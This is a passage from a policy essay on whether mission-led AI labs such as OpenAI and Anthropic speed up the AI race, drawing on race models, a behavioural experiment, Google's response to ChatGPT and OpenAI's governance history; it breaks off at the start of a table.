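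On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies found the flaws, which have always existed in the underlying mathematics, while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the findings didn't affect the government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

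The warning had already changed what people did. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that three days earlier the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged faster encryption upgrades because of what AI companies had privately revealed, and that eight large technology companies had backed the call. Anthropic and OpenAI also moved up their own upgrades from several years away to the first half of 2027. That is more persuasive than a statement, because companies don't usually rearrange years of engineering work for publicity.

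A university could hardly have given this warning, since it wouldn't have had the models. But the world may not have needed both OpenAI and Anthropic. If they found the same weaknesses, the government would have heard about them from OpenAI even if Anthropic had never existed.

The warning also confused the public. Early that week Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards themselves. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. Rumours spread that AI was about to break encryption in general, and Bitcoin plunged. By Saturday a US official was telling reporters that people didn't need to hoard food.

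Most outsiders had to take the December findings on trust. With HAWK, anyone could run the code, but this time the labs withheld their methods so that attackers couldn't use them. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the Americans, had confirmed the discovery was new and valid. That is a useful check, but only governments could make it.

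More importantly, the warning was about other people's mathematics, and it cost the labs little in sales while showing how capable their models were. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, the company would have to tell the world that its own products were too dangerous to develop further. Nobody knows whether it would do that, or whether people would believe it. Axios noted in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models didn't pose unacceptable risks.

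In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of danger in cybersecurity. It limited the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers at first, but still planned to release the model broadly.

The labs are also warning about dangers they help to create. *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (Axios, 2026) reports that the two labs and more than 100 other companies said in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Such a warning is worth less if the lab giving it also made the danger arrive sooner. In their December statement, the two labs cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which is the "someone else will build it" argument again.

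### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Funders can also try to influence a lab. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years, and its executive director at the time, Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the case for the grant depended much more on this partnership than on the money. Karnofsky would help oversee safety and governance, and planned to visit about once a week to argue for alignment research and serious analysis of future policy problems.

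Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to one of the few companies or nonprofits outside academia that had top researchers and were openly working towards transformative AI. It thought such organisations would be essential for making safety research respectable and for shaping policy if transformative AI seemed near. If that happened within 20 years, it expected OpenAI to have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

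That forecast has held up very well. But the published reasoning has a large gap, because it leaves out the possibility that supporting OpenAI might speed up the technology.

Open Philanthropy had picked OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates largely on the views of its technical advisers. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, to its credit, but disclosing them did not make the advice independent.

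It set itself three main questions for later reviews:

- Had the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, or to Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI groups?
- How far did the two organisations' leaders still agree about the risks?

The second question is easy to answer, because OpenAI went on to make ChatGPT. The evidence on the third is mixed at best. Within four years, Amodei and six other researchers had left to start a competitor, reportedly because they didn't trust OpenAI's leaders on safety.

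The first question matters most, and nobody has answered it publicly. Someone close to the grant, who had discussed it with Karnofsky, later wrote that it is hard to tell what difference any board member makes. According to this person, Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. Karnofsky said in a later interview that faster AI leaves less time to prepare, but that it was "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been bad for the world. He also thought OpenAI had set some important precedents.

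The same person close to the grant doubted that it had sped OpenAI up, because without it OpenAI would most likely have raised money from investors sooner or received more from its other donors. This is plausible, since the grant was only 3% of the $1 billion that donors had already pledged. Critics reply that more money buys more experiments, any one of which might produce the result that attracts the next investor.

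If the money hardly mattered, we should judge the grant by the board seat. Few outsiders will have a better chance to influence a lab than Karnofsky had, with a vote, weekly visits and leaders who seemed to share his values. Yet almost a decade later, the public cannot confidently trace any decision to him. He may have had a lot of influence that confidentiality hides. But if it is this hard to show that a board member influenced his own lab, people should be cautious about claims that one lab has transformed the conduct of its rivals.

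### Carlsmith's assessment of Anthropic

Carlsmith had to weigh the same kind of evidence when he moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in 2025. He judged Anthropic "net positive in expectation", meaning he thought its possible benefits, weighted by their probability, outweighed its possible harms, weighted the same way. He was less sure of this than he would like to be.

He listed good things that frontier companies are unusually well placed to do and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do. It can set good norms for the industry, publish alignment research on frontier models, show people examples of frightening behaviour, and support suitable regulation and pauses. It might also switch to using AI for large amounts of alignment research when the time is right, or raise the alarm. He weighed these against Anthropic's contribution to racing, shorter timelines and risky development.

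Carlsmith didn't put numbers on either side. He also distrusted any story in which Anthropic does good by taking steps that would badly hurt its business, and that doubt applies to much of the list. Publishing a framework or supporting a law that requires what the company already does would hurt the business little, but supporting a pause would hurt it more. Carlsmith wished he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out of the race if that became the right choice.

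Carlsmith has a financial interest in Anthropic. He planned to accept shares, at least at first, and acknowledged that they might distort his decisions. His doubts go against that interest, so they are somewhat more persuasive than his favourable verdict. The verdict still has some value, because he published his worries about AI long before Anthropic paid him.

### When reckless labs ignore the research

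Much of Carlsmith's positive case depends on other companies adopting what Anthropic learns. Matuschak complained in *Anthropic* (2023) that the company's strategy essay never explained why other labs would take any notice of its safety work.

Some advocates of regulation argue that safety research can backfire. If careful labs adopt a new safeguard that slows them down and reckless labs ignore it, a reckless lab becomes more likely to lead.

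Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful lab and a reckless one are equally likely to build the first superintelligence, with a 10% and a 30% risk of catastrophe respectively. The overall risk is 20%. Researchers then discover a method that cuts either lab's risk by a fifth but takes time to apply. Only the careful lab uses it. Its risk falls to 8%, but its chance of getting there first falls to 35%. The overall risk is now

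0.35 × 8% + 0.65 × 30% = 22.3%.

The world is less safe even though the method works. If a law required both labs to use it, neither would fall behind, and the risk would drop to 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 24% = 16%.

The argument depends on how much safety work slows a lab down. On these figures, the method does harm only if the careful lab's chance of winning falls below about 45%. So far there is little sign of such a slowdown. Anthropic has the best safety grade of the nine companies in the index, and Parekh judged in October 2026 that it had also overtaken OpenAI.

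Some safety methods also improve products, which gives even reckless companies a strong reason to adopt them. Anthropic gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of safety research that also produces economic value, though that value sometimes leads people to doubt that it counts as safety research.

The objection is much stronger for safeguards that take time and bring in no revenue. Anthropic made a similar point when it endorsed SB 53, warning that without such a law labs might face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. Publishing research on these safeguards won't be enough, and a careful lab would also have to support laws that make its rivals use them, including laws that reduce its own sales.

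## Does another careful lab speed up the race?

A new frontier lab can make AI more dangerous through acceleration, where dangerous systems arrive sooner, or through race dynamics, where competition leads each lab to take less care over what it builds. A lab can cause either one without the other. If a lab published a much better training method and then shut down, it would bring dangerous systems closer without adding a competitor. A lab that discovered nothing but always stayed a few weeks behind the leader might hardly change when those systems arrive, but it could still make the leader skip the last round of tests.

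A careful lab can speed up the race by giving rivals useful ideas or by putting them under competitive pressure, and a precaution against one may be useless against the other. For example, Anthropic generally keeps its capabilities research to itself, so its ideas help rivals less, but this does not relieve the pressure they feel when Anthropic takes their customers.

### Hoffman's case against OpenAI

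In OpenAI's second year, the blogger Hoffman (2017) argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that DeepMind was more dangerous with OpenAI close behind it. He thought DeepMind's comfortable lead gave its researchers time to stop and check their work if they came close to something really dangerous, and that a credible rival would take that time away. He also worried that OpenAI's published results would help other labs catch up, including some that cared less about safety.

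Each lab makes this worse by trusting itself more than it trusts the other. If one suspects that its rival is about to launch something unsafe, it may skip safety steps to launch first, and the rival sees this and hurries too. Hoffman mainly feared a sudden jump, in which an AI improves itself faster than people can keep up, leaving them only one chance to make it safe. He allowed that if progress stayed gradual, people might have plenty of time to correct their mistakes.

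He thought it more likely that neither lab was working on anything relevant to superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI would do harm by drawing money, attention and talented people away from groups that worked directly on alignment. OpenAI's research has turned out to be far more relevant than he expected, so his argument about racing is now the more important one.

Andrew Schreiber, a reader, agreed that an arms race was coming, but thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had done far more to start it. AlphaGo had beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 and then won all 60 of its games against other professionals. Schreiber thought this had humiliated scientists and officials in countries where Go matters far more than chess does in the West, and he pointed to the supercomputers that China and Japan were building. Another reader noted that Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu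 all had large research groups before OpenAI existed. Hoffman conceded that he might have overrated DeepMind.

These replies are good evidence that OpenAI didn't start the race, but a late entrant can still make the others go faster. AlphaGo is also an awkward example for defenders of mission-led labs, because if it started the race, then the race was started by DeepMind, a lab whose leaders worried about safety.

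### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this kind of worry into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*, which represents how fast it could go without any precautions.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
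3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the others.

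Enmity measures how bad a team thinks a rival's victory would be, from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's victory seems as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the example of 0.4, where the team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. If there are *n* teams and each has chosen safety *s*, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. The extra risk of disaster is *ε*, but the team bears this cost only if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*. Teams therefore keep cutting until

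*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

The risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least as large as *en*. The table shows the risk when *µ* is 1.

| Number of teams | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

In the right-hand column, two teams take every precaution, and the arrival of a third is enough to create a one-in-three risk of disaster.

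The risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so a third team would not add to the risk if its arrival also cut everyone's enmity by a third. A lab that its rivals trusted might conceivably do that. But founders tend to start labs because they think a rival's victory would be terrible. OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI, so both labs began with a lot of enmity.

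Teams can also reduce enmity by agreeing to share the prize. Bova and colleagues added a "windfall clause" to the model, under which the winner gives away part of its profits. Suppose three teams at enmity 1 all promise half of the prize to causes they value as much as their own winnings, which is a generous assumption. Their effective enmity halves, and the risk falls from 67% to 33%. Two teams with no such promise face a 50% risk, so a new lab that persuaded everyone to sign could lower the overall risk, even though its entry alone would raise it.

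The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their rivals. If every team knows every other team's capability, the risk with two teams at enmity 1 rises from 50% to 67%. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. If a new team appears only 0.1 behind, that level falls to 0.1, which illustrates Hoffman's complaint about OpenAI. Labs now sell their models to the public, so they know a lot about how close their rivals are.

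Adding a team to the race can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does, only weak teams take risks. With more teams, a weak one is less likely to win. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 4, a third team lowers the risk from about 5% to 3%.

The model doesn't represent time, so it describes race dynamics but not acceleration. It also assumes that there is a single prize, that precautions always slow a team down, and that a new team is just like the others. A lab that insisted on complete safety would behave differently. If *µ* is 1 and its two rivals keep their safety at 0.5, it wins only about one race in 24. It would give its rivals little reason to hurry, but it would also have little influence. To matter much at the frontier, a careful lab has to be a serious competitor, and that makes other labs hurry.

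Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every team competes with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated populations of 100 or more developers who competed only with those they were connected to. When a few developers had many more connections than the rest, unsafe development became much rarer, and the need for regulation fell. This somewhat supports the idea that one prominent, careful lab can influence an industry. However, the frontier has only a handful of labs, and nearly all compete directly with one another.

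### Prizes, shared danger and the number of labs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the race in calendar time, so the analysis also covers acceleration. In the model, identical labs divide their computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers. They start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs move more slowly, safety researchers have more time to learn before each stage.

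A lab that hurries collects its profits sooner and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab would ruin all of them, but each lab ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. When three labs race, they put half of their computing power into capabilities research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months.

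Gan also worked out what would happen if every lab had to devote more of its computing power to safety.

| | 5% of computing power for safety | 25% for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 11.8% | 8.2% |
| One rule sets the pace for every lab | 5.8% | 4.1% |

Requiring labs to do safety work helps, but much less than having them move at a common pace. This is partly because racing labs respond to the requirement by taking computing power from customers and raising the share of it used for capabilities research from 50% to 75%.

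In Gan's model, adding labs raises the risk from 53% with two racing labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan divides the same total danger among the labs, however many there are, so this increase comes entirely from the extra incentive to hurry. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

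One of Gan's cases is fairly close to a careful lab among less careful ones. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down a little too, cutting their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is only about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would achieve, and the risk remains slightly above the 53% for two racing labs with no third. Gan didn't design the model for that last comparison, so it is only suggestive.

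In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal safety controls and outside audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it wouldn't slow the race.

The model is more favorable to OpenAI's original policy of openness than Hoffman was. In the model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan warns that real labs publish late, keep some work private and can't stop foreign rivals from reading the rest.

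These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that three labs would choose that pace. The model therefore describes the consequences of a fierce race but isn't evidence that one exists. In the model, each lab also picks a single pace for the whole period and ignores the money it earns from customers along the way. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest would make labs race as fast as in the example. Gan notes that AI researchers in surveys typically put the risk at 5% to 10%, so someone who agrees with them can't rely on this version of the model.

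### When a lab thinks it is the safe one

A founder's belief that their own lab is safer can speed up the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two players deciding when to launch AGI. The first to launch gets nearly all the benefit, but a catastrophe would harm both equally. A player that is sure its rival will launch can't escape the danger by waiting, so if it thinks both systems are equally risky, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision.

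If a lab thinks its own system is safer than its rivals', the risk of catastrophe gives it another reason to launch. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and calculates it by multiplying the harm from a catastrophe by the difference in safety.

For example, suppose launching costs 10 and a catastrophe costs 100. A player believes its own system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 20% chance. Launching a worthless system gives it an expected loss of 10 + 10 = 20. Waiting while the rival launches also gives it an expected loss of 20, so it will launch as soon as its system is worth anything. If it had thought both systems carried a 20% risk, it would have waited until its own was worth 12.5. Raising the cost of a catastrophe widens the gap between these two thresholds, so among players who think their own system is safer, those who most fear AI have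 the strongest reason to launch first.

This is not always a mistake. If the player is right about both risks, and its rival really is about to launch, the world is safer when the player goes first. But both players may believe they are the safer one, and at least one must be wrong. Tan says Amodei, Altman and Musk have justified their haste by saying they would handle AI better than their rivals.

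The result depends on the assumptions that there is a single prize and that the rival is certain to launch. The second is a strong form of the "someone else will build it" premise. Tan acknowledges that in another recent model, where players can still choose whether to start racing, restraint is stable when the danger is large enough.

### An experiment with 338 people

In models like these, labs calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people actually behave. They recruited 338 people online and paired them to play companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of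 ending each round.

The player who got furthest won a prize, but a winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as people facing 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that people who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often and people who were ahead chose it less. That fits Hoffman's view that a comfortable lead leaves room for caution. However, the evidence is weak, because the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113).

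The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. People were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so, and more likely to switch to safety after a safe move. This gives a little support to Anthropic's hope for a "race to the top", because good behaviour can spread just as bad behaviour does. But winners tended to have made more unsafe choices than losers.

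Players in the experiment could harm only themselves, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. Each race also had only two players, so the experiment can't show what happens when a third joins.

### Google's response to ChatGPT

The best-documented case of one lab hurrying another began on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google had announced a similar system, LaMDA, in 2021 and had let a group of novelists and other writers test a version, but had not released it widely. Four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google, said in an interview that it wouldn't be responsible for Google to lead the way in letting people mass-produce text without any controls (quoted in O'Brien, 2023, *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*).

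Google also had commercial reasons for caution. Current and former employees said executives feared for the company's reputation and its search advertising, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, told staff the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup", Entrepreneur reported.

That caution didn't last long. By late December, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended dozens of meetings to prioritise a response to what the company saw as a "code red", according to SiliconANGLE's (2022) summary of a New York Times report. An internal memo told one AI team to prioritise a response to ChatGPT. On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google said it was testing a chatbot called Bard and planned to release it widely within weeks.

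OpenAI clearly made Google move faster. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Pichai as saying that Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He has an obvious reason to make the delay sound short, and his estimate covers only the launch date of one product. ChatGPT also showed investors and other technology companies that millions of people wanted a chatbot, and Microsoft was soon investing billions of dollars in OpenAI. A popular chatbot from Google might have had much the same effect a few months later, but Google had less reason to promote one because it earned its money from search.

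There is some evidence that Google also took less care. Pichai said that before ChatGPT came out, Google's chatbot still had too many problems to release. Over the next two years, Google's AI products generated historically inaccurate pictures and told people to eat glue and rocks. These failures suggest that Google had lowered its standards for releasing products, but they are weak evidence about how it tested for catastrophic risks.

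OpenAI's founders thought it would be good for someone other than Google to build transformative AI first. But in 2022 Google held back, though partly for selfish reasons, and OpenAI, the lab with the charitable mission, went ahead.

Three years later, in December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" of his own after Google released Gemini 3. He moved staff onto improving ChatGPT, and Goldman reports that he postponed other projects, including advertising. She doesn't mention any cut to safety work. A company can work faster by dropping projects unrelated to safety, so a "code red" is stronger evidence that a company is speeding up than that it is being careless.

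### Anthropic's first Claude and the dispute about the frontier

Anthropic also trained a chatbot, an early version of Claude, in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, but kept it back for safety research. Anthropic said it released Claude to the public only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

This is the clearest case of a mission-led lab giving up an advantage to avoid speeding up the race. The decision probably hurt Anthropic a great deal, since many people came to use "ChatGPT" as another word for AI. But it can't have delayed powerful public chatbots by more than about eight months, because OpenAI released one that November.

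Three organisations had chatbots like this in 2022. Two held back, but the third released its own. Philosophers call this the "unilateralist's curse": when any one of several groups can act alone, the keenest group sets the timing for all of them. Each new lab adds another group that might go first. In this case, however, the extra lab that went first was OpenAI, and Anthropic's existence doesn't seem to have brought the release forward.

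Anthropic's later conduct is harder to defend. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, got the impression from talking to Dario Amodei that Anthropic had committed to not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only its second-best ones, and would wait for a competitor to go first. In the online discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a reader recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front, but not at the very front, to avoid making the race worse.

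In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said advanced the frontier, and its new models now routinely do the same. Some employees have said that holding back was a priority in the early years but never an explicit commitment. Outsiders can't tell from this whether Amodei broke a promise, changed his mind, or described a plan loosely to people who heard it as a promise.

The change in the company's behaviour matters more for the race. While Anthropic released models that were no better than its rivals', it gave them little reason to hurry. Once it began releasing better ones, they had to respond. Even if Anthropic had stayed just behind the leader, though, it would still have added pressure. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is less safe the closer the second team is, and a lab just behind the leader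 is as close as a second team can be.

### What the record cannot settle

Nobody can observe how the past decade would have gone without OpenAI or Anthropic. Estimating OpenAI's whole effect would require knowing whether Google would have stayed cautious, where OpenAI's researchers would have worked instead, and how soon investors would have noticed language models.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has sped up the race or slowed it down. When its founders left OpenAI, they took experienced researchers away from the lab that was about to start the chatbot boom, which may have slowed OpenAI down. But their departure also created a close rival to OpenAI, which, by Hoffman's argument, left OpenAI less free to be careful.

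A new lab's effect on other labs' caution is harder to measure than its effect on their speed. Release dates are public, but there is no record of a safety test that a lab would have run with another three months. Estimates based on the public record will therefore tend to capture acceleration better than race dynamics, even if race dynamics do more harm.

There is strong evidence that OpenAI brought public chatbots forward by at least some months, but less evidence that it made other labs careless about the most serious dangers. Anthropic probably added little to the race in 2022 and much more after it began to release the most capable models. How much this raised the risk of a catastrophe depends on whether the extra months would have been useful, and some defenders of the labs think they would have done more harm than good.

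### Would waiting store up a bigger jump?

These defenders accept that the labs sped up the race but think the world is safer for it. If the labs had held back, they argue, engineers would still have made faster chips. Whoever eventually trained a large model could have used all that computing power at once, and the world would have gone from weak AI to very powerful AI in a single jump. When labs build each system as soon as they can, they use the computing power as it arrives. Society gets used to weak systems before it faces strong ones, and researchers find problems while the stakes are still low.

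This argument has some merit. The first safety frameworks, the companies' promises at the Seoul summit and California's law on frontier AI all came within three years of ChatGPT. Legislators probably would not have taken such an interest in a technology that nobody outside a few laboratories had used.

Gan's model can show how big the jump might be. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. During a two-year pause, computing power would therefore grow 16-fold, and research would then go four times as fast. With those numbers, Gan's equations give a dangerous period of about six and a half months instead of 18. The labs would stop for 24 months but finish only about 12 and a half months later than without the pause.

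In the same equations, however, the pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 28%. Safety researchers keep working while the labs wait, and what they learn makes each later stage less dangerous. This extra knowledge reduces the risk by more than the jump increases it.

That assumes safety researchers learn at the same rate however weak their models are. If they learned nothing during the pause, going ahead would be better in Gan's model, because waiting would only mean more time spent with dangerous systems. Anthropic has argued since 2023 that much of the most important safety research needs frontier models. If that is right, 28% overstates the value of a pause. Disagreements about stockpiled computing power are therefore often about how much researchers could still learn from existing models.

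Another objection is that chipmakers build what their customers order, and frontier labs order a lot. If the labs stopped buying, chipmakers would have less money and less reason to expand, and the stockpile would grow more slowly than Gan assumes. A new lab that orders huge numbers of chips therefore adds to the stockpile it claims to be using up.

Labs also make the stockpile more powerful when they find more efficient ways to train models, because every existing chip can then do more. The argument is therefore at most a reason to use the available chips steadily, and a poor defence of capabilities research that lets those chips do more.

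Finally, labs would not have to use all their computing power as soon as a pause ends. They could train gradually larger models and test each one. But they would be tempted to jump straight to the largest model because a rival might do so first, and each additional lab makes it more likely that a rival will.

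## Whether a lab keeps its priority on benefit as it grows

A lab that kept moving slowly after a pause, while a rival jumped to the largest model, would lose customers and perhaps its place at the frontier. The argument for building mission-led labs depends on their willingness to accept such losses when benefit requires it, even after they have grown large and rich.

A lab shows its priority by what it does when benefit and commercial success conflict. Its leaders' intentions are a weaker guide, because people can be sincere and still choose the money when the time comes. A mission statement is weaker still, because any lab can write one. Most ordinary decisions also reveal little. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an essay on its governance, that public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most of its day-to-day decisions. If so, a company that cared only about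 profit would usually make the same decisions. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that she expects the real test to come when public benefit "becomes costly".

### How a lab drifts

Frontier training costs more than donors will give, so a lab needs investors, and it needs revenue to give them a return. Customers pay for the best model they can get, so a lab earns more by releasing early. A few extra weeks of testing then cost the lab money it has already promised.

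A lab can lose its priority on benefit without anyone abandoning the mission. At each step, its leaders can truthfully say that a lab without money has no influence, but the same reasoning also supports the next step. Suppose a lab shortens its testing period by a tenth each year to keep up with its rivals. After seven years, it tests for less than half as long as it used to, although no single change looked drastic.

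Anthropic's accounts show how strong the commercial pressure on a lab can become. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Its computing commitments of roughly $800 billion equal about 12 years of revenue at that level, so it has to keep growing very fast to pay for them. But it had $131 billion on hand in October, nearly eight quarters of revenue, so it could certainly have afforded to hold back one model for a few months.

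Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that every AI company's board should work out what a 90-day delay would cost before approving a launch, including continuing computing bills and the effect on executives' pay. A board that has budgeted only for a fast launch will find it much harder to agree when the safety team asks for more time.

Shares give people at the labs a personal reason to favour growth. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, revealed in court that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's seven founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each. At the November offer price of $83, each holding was worth almost $20 billion. The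 founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion at that price. The pledge weakens the selfish motive, but people who plan to give their wealth to good causes also have a reason to want more to give.

People who own shares in a lab may find the arguments for releasing a model slightly more convincing than they otherwise would, and the colleagues who might correct them own shares too. This is a likelier problem than people knowingly risking a catastrophe to become richer, which few would do.

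Colleagues at a lab also tend to share an outlook. Kreps describes "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley in which people really believe they are working for the good of humanity. Recruitment and resignation can both make this worse. If 200 people at a lab of 1,000 think it does more harm than good, and half of them leave, the doubters' share falls from 20% to 11%. The remaining staff are then more confident on average, although nobody has changed their mind. Anthropic's founders may have had this effect on OpenAI when they left.

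### OpenAI from charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI spent its first years as a charity. When its leaders added a for-profit arm in 2019, they capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose directors kept control of the whole organisation.

The cap would matter only if OpenAI became extremely valuable, but that was the case its founders worried about. If AGI produced most of the world's wealth, they wanted that wealth to go to a charity.

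In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their control to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that safety concerns were part of the reason, and that nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor. Altman returned within days. Two of the directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their board seats.

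The nonprofit had the formal power to dismiss anyone at OpenAI, but the staff could take their knowledge to Microsoft, which had the computers they needed, and leave the nonprofit in control of a company with no staff. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. But the directors had explained themselves so poorly that a conscientious employee could easily have thought they were wrecking the organisation for no good reason, so it would be unfair to conclude that the staff chose money over safety.

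Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, think that directors who guard a mission can end up defeating it, which they call the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman has outlasted the directors who thought he could not be trusted to lead safely.

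OpenAI completed another restructuring in October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation without a cap on investors' returns, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about a quarter in it. The foundation appoints all of the company's directors, and its safety committee can veto safety decisions. Fried told Gioino that the new directors are hardly more constrained than those of 2023. But he also pointed out that Altman had selected the current board, and that nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. To check the company, these directors would often have to overrule their own decisions.

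The foundation's stake in OpenAI makes it one of the richest charities in the world, provided that OpenAI does well. The foundation can do a great deal of good with OpenAI's profits, but vetoing a lucrative product would leave it less money for its other causes.

OpenAI edited its stated mission as it grew. American nonprofits must describe their mission in their tax returns, and the authorities can use the description to judge whether a charity still qualifies for its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the versions from 2016 to 2024.

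| Tax year | Stated mission or change |
|---|---|
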